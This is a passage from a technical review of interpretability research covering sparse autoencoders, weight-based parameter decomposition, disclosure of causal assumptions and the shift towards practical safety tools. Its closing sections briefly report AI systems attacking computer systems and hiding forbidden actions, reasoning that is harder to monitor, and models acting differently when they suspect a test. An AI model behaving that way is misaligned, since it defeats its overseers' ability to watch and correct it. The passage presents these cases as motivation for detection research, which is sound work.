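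However, the fitted curve passes through the average activation for every day in between, so the outputs should come in the right order even if the days are just separate clusters. Wurgaft and colleagues partly addressed this objection with a reverse test, in which they specified a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. But the researchers changed the model's answer directly and left the variables it uses to reach that answer to future work.

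To show that a model computes with a curve, researchers therefore need to test the operation as well as the shape. In calendar arithmetic, rotation and ordinary addition would have different intermediate steps. Rotating August by six months gives February directly, whereas addition first gives 14, which isn't a position on the circle of months. For character counts, the attention heads' weights carry out the proposed rotation, and changing the count within the subspace changes the line break.

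The operation also determines how much of the curve matters. In a minimal model of numbers, *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) found that intervening on one component of the geometry could change a single operation without preserving the overall shape.

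## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A model's weights determine whether it rotates a point on a circle or adds to it. With most interpretability methods, researchers look for structure in the activations first and then study what the model does with it. Some researchers argue that this order can't work in general, because activations alone don't show which directions later layers use. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in the recorded numbers, from features of the model, which are the variables its computation uses.

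### Same activations, different features

Suppose a layer has one direction for each colour and each shape, and uses them to represent a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. In the order (red, blue, square, circle), the red square is (1, 0, 1, 0). Sparsity favours one latent per object over separate latents for colours and shapes, as with the coloured shapes that Leask and colleagues described.

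Suppose two networks share this layer but differ in a neuron that reads from it. In network A the neuron computes ReLU(red − 0.5), so it fires for both red objects. In network B it computes ReLU(red + square − 1.5), so it fires only for the red square. The layer's activations on the four objects are the same in both networks, so an SAE trained on them learns the same latents. The latent for red squares matches what the neuron reads in network B but not in network A. Any method that uses only these activations must give the same answer about what the neuron reads in both networks, so it must be wrong about at least one.

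The other example is a group of ten neurons that approximates x² between −5 and 5. Five of them compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and so on up to ReLU(x − 4), and the other five do the same with −x. Each set of five has output weights (1, 2, 2, 2, 2). For x = 3, the output is 3 + 2 · 2 + 2 · 1 = 9. The result is exact at whole numbers and off by at most 0.25 in between.

The ten activations span ten dimensions, but the output depends on only one direction, the one given by the output weights. This direction can't be identified from the activations alone, because the same activations would produce |x| if the output weights were (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for each group. Principal component analysis would pick the wrong direction. If x and −x are equally common, the direction along which the activations vary most gives opposite readings for 3 and −3, although both have the square 9.

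The output weights are easy to look up in a network this small. It would be much harder in a layer whose 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each, because each neuron would help compute 20 functions on average. An SAE might find directions in that layer that look meaningful, since the neurons for one function respond to related inputs, but the next layer might use few of those directions.

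### Adding information about the rest of the network

Researchers can amplify or remove a latent and check whether the output changes as its label predicts. This test helps, but a direction that only overlaps with one of the model's features may also pass it. In network A, for example, amplifying the "red square" latent excites the neuron, as the label predicts, because the latent's direction includes red.

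Other training objectives bring in some of the missing information. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. End-to-end training adjusts an SAE so that the model's final output stays the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. A transcoder for the x² network wouldn't need to represent the nine unused directions, because it only has to predict the output, but it would still need several latents to approximate x². It might also learn patterns that the model doesn't use. For example, if an MLP just rotates a plane, and the data lie on a curve in that plane, a transcoder can learn a separate latent for each stretch of the curve.

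A more relaxed view is that a readable description is good enough. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so someone who studies both can work out how red affects later layers. Critics answer that someone could also work this out by studying individual neurons, which describe the activations without any error, and that the aim of interpretability is to find the variables the model itself uses. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Either description is enough for detecting red objects, but predicting how network A responds to a red triangle requires knowing that its neuron responds to colour alone.

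### Weights as a sum of mechanisms

The proposed remedy is to decompose the weights. In the first example, the weights directly distinguish the two networks, since the neuron's read vector is (1, 0, 0, 0) in network A and (1, 0, 1, 0) in network B. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the case for this approach: if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

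Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of components:

θ = Σ_c P_c

Each component P_c has a value for every weight in the network, though most can be zero. As few components as possible should be needed on any input, and each should be as simple as possible, which means having low rank and occupying few layers. (A matrix of rank k is a sum of k rank-one matrices uvᵀ, each of which reads along v and writes along u.) Training repeats three steps:

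1. Run the network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
2. Add up only the components with the largest contributions, run the network with those weights alone, and adjust them to bring the output closer to the original.
3. Adjust all the components so that they add up to θ, and penalise the active ones for their rank.

Braun and his co-authors suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination.

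The tests of APD used small networks built so that the right answer would be known. One network squeezes five features into two dimensions and then recovers them. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so there should be one component per column. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, can't find more than two components in this matrix. APD found all five, with an average cosine of 0.998 to the true columns but only 89% of their length. In a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function.

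APD is too expensive for large networks, because each component takes as much memory as the network itself. It also works only with carefully tuned settings, including the number of components to keep. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, and they train small networks to estimate how much each one is needed on the current input. The estimate g_c runs from 0 to 1. In training, they multiply each subcomponent by a random number between g_c and 1:

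W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with m_c between g_c and 1

A subcomponent with g_c = 1 stays as it is, while one with g_c = 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The output should be the same in every case. A penalty pushes the g_c estimates towards zero, so that only subcomponents needed to produce that output keep high values.

The random numbers rule out a trick that resembles the splitting of SAE latents. Suppose W is the two-dimensional identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. Two subcomponents are enough to reproduce W, but most inputs need both. A decomposition could reduce the penalty by adding a special subcomponent for each common input. For x = (0.6, 0.8), the matrix xxᵀ alone returns x unchanged, so it could be the only subcomponent marked as needed. But the random numbers will sometimes also switch on the subcomponent for another input, such as yyᵀ for y = (0.8, 0.6). That adds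 0.96y, or about (0.77, 0.58), and the output becomes about (1.37, 1.38) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

With this method, the subcomponents for the five-feature network had a cosine of 1.000 with the true columns and almost exactly the right length. On the network with 100 functions, APD had split the matrix that writes the neurons' output into about 100 components, whereas the newer method treated it as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen setting. They were unsure beforehand which answer was right, so the "known answer" for this matrix came partly from the method they were testing.

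### Decomposing language models

In April 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reported the first decomposition of a whole language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that the researchers had trained themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), chooses how much to shrink the unneeded subcomponents both at random and by gradient ascent, which searches for the combination that damages the output most.

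VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents, of which about 10,000 are in active use. The model needs 205 of them for an average token. The table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
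| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

A model that has lost 88% of its training by this measure is a rough copy of the original, but SAEs do no better. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimates that inserting a single state-of-the-art SAE usually reduces a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth of the compute. The comparison is only approximate because the two figures come from different models.

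VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders trained with their usual objectives for the same number of active parts, but this lead disappeared when the objectives matched. The methods differed more clearly in how they used extra capacity. Transcoders used nearly every latent they had, while VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half or four times the usual number.

It also found units that span multiple attention heads. Several heads in one layer attend to the previous token, and a single pair of subcomponents spread across those heads accounts for much of this behaviour. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

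The adversarial search affects what counts as an explanation. When the model completes "< u , v" with ">", 14 subcomponents reproduce the answer if all the others are off, but they fail completely if an adversary can switch some of the others partly back on. For the similar prediction after "< u", an explanation that withstands the adversary has 162 subcomponents. In a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say these results cast doubt on the small subnetworks that other methods find.

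VPD doesn't fully meet its own standard. The divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, but 25 after 160 steps, when the output bore no relation to the original. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from many unused parts, but they admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

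### Bringing the activations back

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that we can't tell from the weights alone which one the model uses on real inputs. In their method, ASPD, an SAE-like encoder finds sparse features in the residual stream, and each feature switches one rank-one weight component on or off. Together, the active components have to reproduce the matrix's output. Checking this output takes less compute than tracing every change through to the end of the model. They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and single matrices in larger models.

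To compare methods, they showed a language model four passages on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. They tested one matrix in each model:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

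This is a poor result for VPD in larger models, but the test measures whether passages look alike, which is weak evidence that a component is a unit of the model. In a second test, Cao et al. removed components and checked whether this affected only the chosen features. ASPD also did much better than VPD on this test, but the features came from a separately trained SAE, so the test itself relied on a decomposition of activations.

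ASPD also gives up some advantages of weight decomposition. Its components don't have to add up to the original weights, and it doesn't require that unneeded components can be switched on harmlessly. Because sparse activation features control the components, ASPD could learn separate components for red squares and red circles in network A, even though the network treats them alike.

### What parameter decomposition assumes

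APD and its successors use rank as a measure of simplicity. Rotating the circle of weekdays takes a matrix of rank two, so VPD has to split the rotation into two rank-one subcomponents. It then regroups them in a clustering step that its developers didn't tune carefully. Low rank doesn't guarantee simplicity either. Some of VPD's subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when their reading was positive and another when it was negative, like the two poles of a neuron.

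The method can separate two mechanisms only if some inputs need one without the other. According to a comment under the forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would have trouble with circuits in the same layer that are all in use on every token.

Ablation can miss a mechanism that the model uses. If either of two active mechanisms is enough to produce the right answer, removing one doesn't change the answer, so the penalty favours marking only the other as needed. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, say that parameter decomposition hasn't solved this problem. The problem may be common in factual recall, where models often have several paths to the same answer.

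Finally, the result depends on the inputs. If every input lies along (1, 0), a component that reads along (1, 0) and one that reads along (1, 5) behave identically, but they respond differently to (0, 1). Vigouroux and Sharkey had this problem when they decomposed a 12-layer transformer using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The components reproduced the right completions, "np" and "pd", but removing any of them disrupted the model on other text. They solved this by also training the decomposition on general text, with a catch-all component for everything not needed for the two prompts. A full decomposition has the same weakness for any kind of text missing from its training data.

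### Whether a component is more the model's own than a latent

The fact that weight components add up to the original weights is weak evidence that they are features, because neurons meet the same condition. An MLP's input matrix is the sum of one rank-one matrix per neuron. Braun and his co-authors accept that a neuron-by-neuron account is perfectly accurate, but reject it because it is needlessly long. Their decomposition differs by favoring few and simple components, an assumption much like an SAE's preference for few active latents. But an SAE is meant to reconstruct the activations from few latents, whereas parameter decomposition is meant to preserve the output with few components. Preserving the output is closer to what it means for a model to use something, so in principle there is a better case for treating a weight component as a feature than an SAE latent.

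Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when VPD decomposes the same model with two random seeds, the best matches between subcomponents have an average cosine of 0.48 for the write vectors and 0.51 for the read vectors. The best match among a few thousand random vectors in 768 dimensions would be about 0.15, so the agreement is above chance, but it is below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required before counting an SAE latent as shared. Part of the disagreement may be harmless, because two runs can find different subcomponents for the same mechanism. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix equals both (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ and (0.6, 0.8)(0.6, 0.8)ᵀ + (0.8, −0.6)(0.8, −0.6)ᵀ. Comparing whole groups of subcomponents would therefore be a fairer test.

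Edits provide some further evidence. Bushnaq and his colleagues changed the write vector of one subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons, and the model then completed them as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects than the edit. As with ROME, a successful edit is weak evidence by itself.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's edit of the 12-layer transformer is more convincing. They took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas", and swapped the write vectors within each pair, rescaling them to fit. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training hadn't optimised the subcomponents for this swap, and both write vectors in each pair came from the decomposition. The researchers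 acknowledge that short memorised sequences are a relatively easy target.

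## Stating the assumptions, or judging tools by their use

Many of the mistakes so far came from a premise that the original paper left unstated, and were found only when someone later tested it. If Li and colleagues had stated that their Othello probes assumed the network tracks disc colour, somebody might have tried other labels sooner. Some researchers therefore want papers to state such premises from the start. Others would rather stop arguing about whether a direction is a feature and ask whether the tools built on it are useful.

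### An audit of ten papers

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as econometrics papers do. For example, an economist who compares the wages of people who took a training course with the wages of people who didn't has to assume that the two groups would have earned the same without the course, and readers expect the paper to state and defend that assumption. Economists still argue about such assumptions, but stating them makes it clear what they disagree about.

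Lin and Liu distinguish validating a claim from identifying a cause. A validation score describes an experimental result, such as how far a patch shifted the output. To identify the cause, researchers have to show that the proposed mechanism alone produced the shift, which requires assumptions that the score doesn't test. For instance, patching the MLP direction for name order in GPT-2 had a large effect, although the MLP hardly conveys name order on ordinary sentences.

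Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers, including Bricken's on sparse autoencoders and Makelov's on patching. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, which separated validation from identification, were both studies of how validation fails.

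These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Lin and Liu don't present them as an estimate for the whole field, because they picked the papers by hand and a single person coded them. The absence of a dedicated section also means little when researchers in the field don't customarily write one.

An extension to 30 papers adds limited evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither found a dedicated section in any of the papers, but this result was almost guaranteed, since a section in the main text wouldn't show up in an abstract. Lin and Liu nevertheless treat it as their most robust finding. They counted 19 or 26 papers that relied on a validation score, depending on how they settled disagreements between the coders.

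The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Given how often each coder used each label, they would have agreed about 42% of the time by chance. They therefore achieved (57 − 42)/(100 − 42), or 0.26, of the possible improvement on chance, a figure called Cohen's kappa. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could also mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that an abstract is too short to settle the question.

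Some of their descriptions of the audited papers are also wrong or doubtful:

- They write that Bricken and colleagues attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2. The model was a one-layer transformer that Bricken's team had trained.
- They describe Makelov's result as two perpendicular directions that had the same effect. In Makelov's argument, two directions that have no effect separately have one when a patch combines them.
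- They fault Wang and colleagues, who published the original analysis of GPT-2's name task in 2023, for never engaging with Makelov's criticism, which by their own account came a year later. Makelov and his co-authors also relied on that analysis to tell the good direction from the bad one.

An audit depends on careful reading, so these errors are a reason to check its other entries against the originals. They weaken the main argument less, since Lin and Liu say it doesn't depend on the counts. A causal claim follows from an experiment only under certain premises, and readers can't assess premises that a paper doesn't state.

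### The template, filled in

Lin and Liu propose five requirements for any paper that makes a causal claim. They sketch how Wang's paper might have met them. Here is how an entry could look for the more successful of Makelov's two directions, the one for name order in GPT-2's residual stream:

| Requirement | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| State in the abstract whether the claim is causal | It is: GPT-2 Small uses this direction to pass on which name came first |
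| Name the strategy for identifying the cause | Swap the direction's value between sentences that differ only in the order of the names |
| List the assumptions, with reasons to believe them | The patch doesn't open a path that ordinary sentences leave unused; the gap between the two names' scores reflects the model's choice |
| Test each core assumption, or say what would count against it | Remove the part of the direction that later heads can't read. The effect falls only from 140.7% to 127.5% |
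| Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails | The direction could still control the output, but it wouldn't show how GPT-2 normally tracks name order |

The fourth entry for the MLP direction would have shown that most of the effect disappeared, and a reviewer could have seen the problem immediately.

However, researchers can only list assumptions they have thought of. A researcher who had never heard of dormant directions would probably have left out the first assumption in the third row. Lin and Liu also concede that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and that authors can avoid the requirement by not using causal language. Disclosure would probably help most with failures that the field already knows about, which is still useful because researchers keep running into them.

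### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose sorting claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates three kinds of causal question. Applied to refusal, they are:

- Association: do certain activations go together with refusals?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, where the model complied, would it have refused if the activations had been different?

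Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish a claim further down the list. A probe, for example, answers only the first question.

In a pilot study, Joshi's team had Claude Opus 4.5, with some human checking, compare the wording of claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 99 of 185 claims (53.5%), the wording could suggest more than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper said its patching experiment had found "the circuit", as if no other existed. When seven language models repeated the coding with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 at 42%. The researchers stress that they measured how a reader might interpret the wording, which doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

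The scheme can be hard to apply even for its designers. Their coding instructions classify "the model encodes X" as a counterfactual claim, so a paper that bases it on a probe overstates its evidence by two levels. Their checklist for other researchers classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which a probe does support. Without an agreed meaning for "encodes", it will be hard to measure how often researchers misuse the word.

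Joshi and her co-authors also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for some such claims. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. The second run shows what would have happened on that prompt, but not that the activation represents what the researcher named it after, or that no other part of the network could have done the same job. Even studies at the highest level of Pearl's scheme leave both questions open.

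Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience instead. They want researchers to ask five questions, and to go back to earlier ones as results come in:

1. Is the neuron, direction or circuit the right thing to study?
2. Does the rest of the network use the information it carries?
3. What does the component do, apart from affecting the output?
4. How do the components depend on one another?
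5. What stays the same across inputs, training runs and models?

They add that the choice of measurement affects every answer.

Experiments on animals show why an effect on behaviour isn't enough to identify what a component does. If researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing suffers immediately, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The immediate effect seems to come from disturbing other regions downstream, so it is weak evidence of what the silenced region normally does. Removing a neuron or a direction from a language model could mislead researchers in the same way.

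Another example concerns how parts are organised. In mice, a planning area on each side of the brain becomes active before a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but not when they silenced both. Each side could evidently restore the other, which an experiment on one side alone wouldn't have shown. The same design would suit factual recall in language models, where several paths often lead to the same answer. Researchers would disable each path separately, then all of them together.

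These are sensible questions, but nobody has shown that researchers who ask them make fewer mistakes. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs to be tested on new cases, before the failures are known.

### Comparing SAEs with simpler methods

A more practical test is whether an interpretability method does better than the alternatives on a task people care about. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts of a different kind from those in the training data. If SAE latents are the concepts the model itself uses, a detector built on them might be expected to work well on unfamiliar prompts. It did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which also took little compute to train. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower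 priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with simpler classifiers in conditions where a good set of concepts should help, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differ from the training data. Averaged over datasets, the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations in every condition.

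SAEs did win on some datasets, but when two methods are about equally good, each will win on some datasets by luck. The researchers therefore built ensembles, which combine several methods. If SAEs had a real advantage on certain kinds of data, adding them to an ensemble should have improved its results. The researchers couldn't find an ensemble with SAEs that consistently beat ensembles of the simpler methods alone. Simple baselines also did about as well as SAEs at spotting spurious correlations and badly labelled datasets, where SAEs had initially looked promising.

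Results for steering were similar. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared ways of making Google's Gemma-2 models write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning came next, and SAEs weren't competitive.

These results are good evidence against using current SAEs as detectors when labelled examples exist, but much weaker evidence about whether latents are features. Suppose that harmful intent accounts for only 0.1% of the variation in a layer's activations. An SAE can leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error, whereas a probe is trained on labels to detect exactly that signal. The latents the SAE did learn might still all be features, and the probe's success does not make its direction a feature.

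The comparison also leaves out the job SAEs seem best suited to, which is finding things nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they consider it reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions. But they argue that if SAEs get better at reconstruction without measurable gains on some useful task, it isn't clear that researchers are getting closer to understanding models.

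### A turn towards practical problems

In December 2025, the DeepMind team turned this attitude into a research programme. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how they moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models and towards problems that matter directly for safety. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real goal. They recommend starting with simple methods such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complex only after those have failed.

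In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda was blunter about the older ambition of near-complete understanding. In a case study on models that behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, the method that worked was to "subtract the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts". That difference is the same kind of crude direction that earlier researchers got from pairs of words, and nobody had to show that the model itself used it as a variable.

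Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3) that the team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that should help with safety right away or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

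One reason is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's activations becomes more important as its text becomes less informative. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey notes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

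Anthropic already uses one tool whose design relies on few assumptions about features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable.

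The descriptions were still informative. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines.

### Trusting a tool on new inputs

The main advantage of judging tools by their use is that we can check the result. Suppose a monitor catches all of 1,000 harmful prompts drawn at random from those it will face in use. Then, whatever the monitor's direction represents, we can be 95% confident that it will miss less than about 0.3% of the harmful prompts it faces, because a monitor with a higher miss rate would catch all 1,000 less than 5% of the time.

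Judging a tool by its use also works only while the prompts keep coming from the same source. Someone who had tested Ying's truth probes only on ordinary statements would have had good reason to trust them, but the probes failed on two kinds of lie. A monitor meant to catch misbehaviour nobody has seen before is normally in this situation, because there are no examples of the relevant cases to test it on.

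Joshi and colleagues argue, against the pragmatists, that success on a proxy task is informative about other situations only if whatever made the tool work is still present there. This is an assumption about the mechanism, and a team that generalizes from proxy tasks relies on it even if they don't state it.

Pragmatists can fairly reply that an explanation of the mechanism can also fail on new inputs. In DeepMind's comparison, there was more reason to think SAEs had found the model's own concepts, but they did worse on unfamiliar prompts. A team can also add tests as new kinds of misbehaviour appear, without settling what a feature is.

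*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports DeepMind's change of course, warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift away from the real goal. A critic commenting under DeepMind's post objects that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so a field that funds only work with foreseeable uses may miss its most important discoveries. That is a reason to continue some basic research, but it doesn't help anyone decide which basic research to believe.

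How much a team has to assume depends on what it wants to do. Joshi and her co-authors suggest that a yes-or-no classifier needs its representation to be correct only up to an invertible linear map, since a linear probe can undo the map. Steering needs the right subspace for the concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge needs the right individual directions. SAE latents vary between training runs, which is therefore a minor problem for classification but a serious one for editing.

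Investigations need the most evidence. When a team wants to know why a model covered something up, an explanation is useful only if it is true, so the team still has to establish what the model represents and uses. A fluent description could easily mislead them. For instance, the two halves of a natural language autoencoder might come to use the word "test" as a code for something else and still reconstruct activations just as accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt. If a model stops behaving differently once the signs of a test are removed, that is better evidence that it had detected them than any description of its activations.
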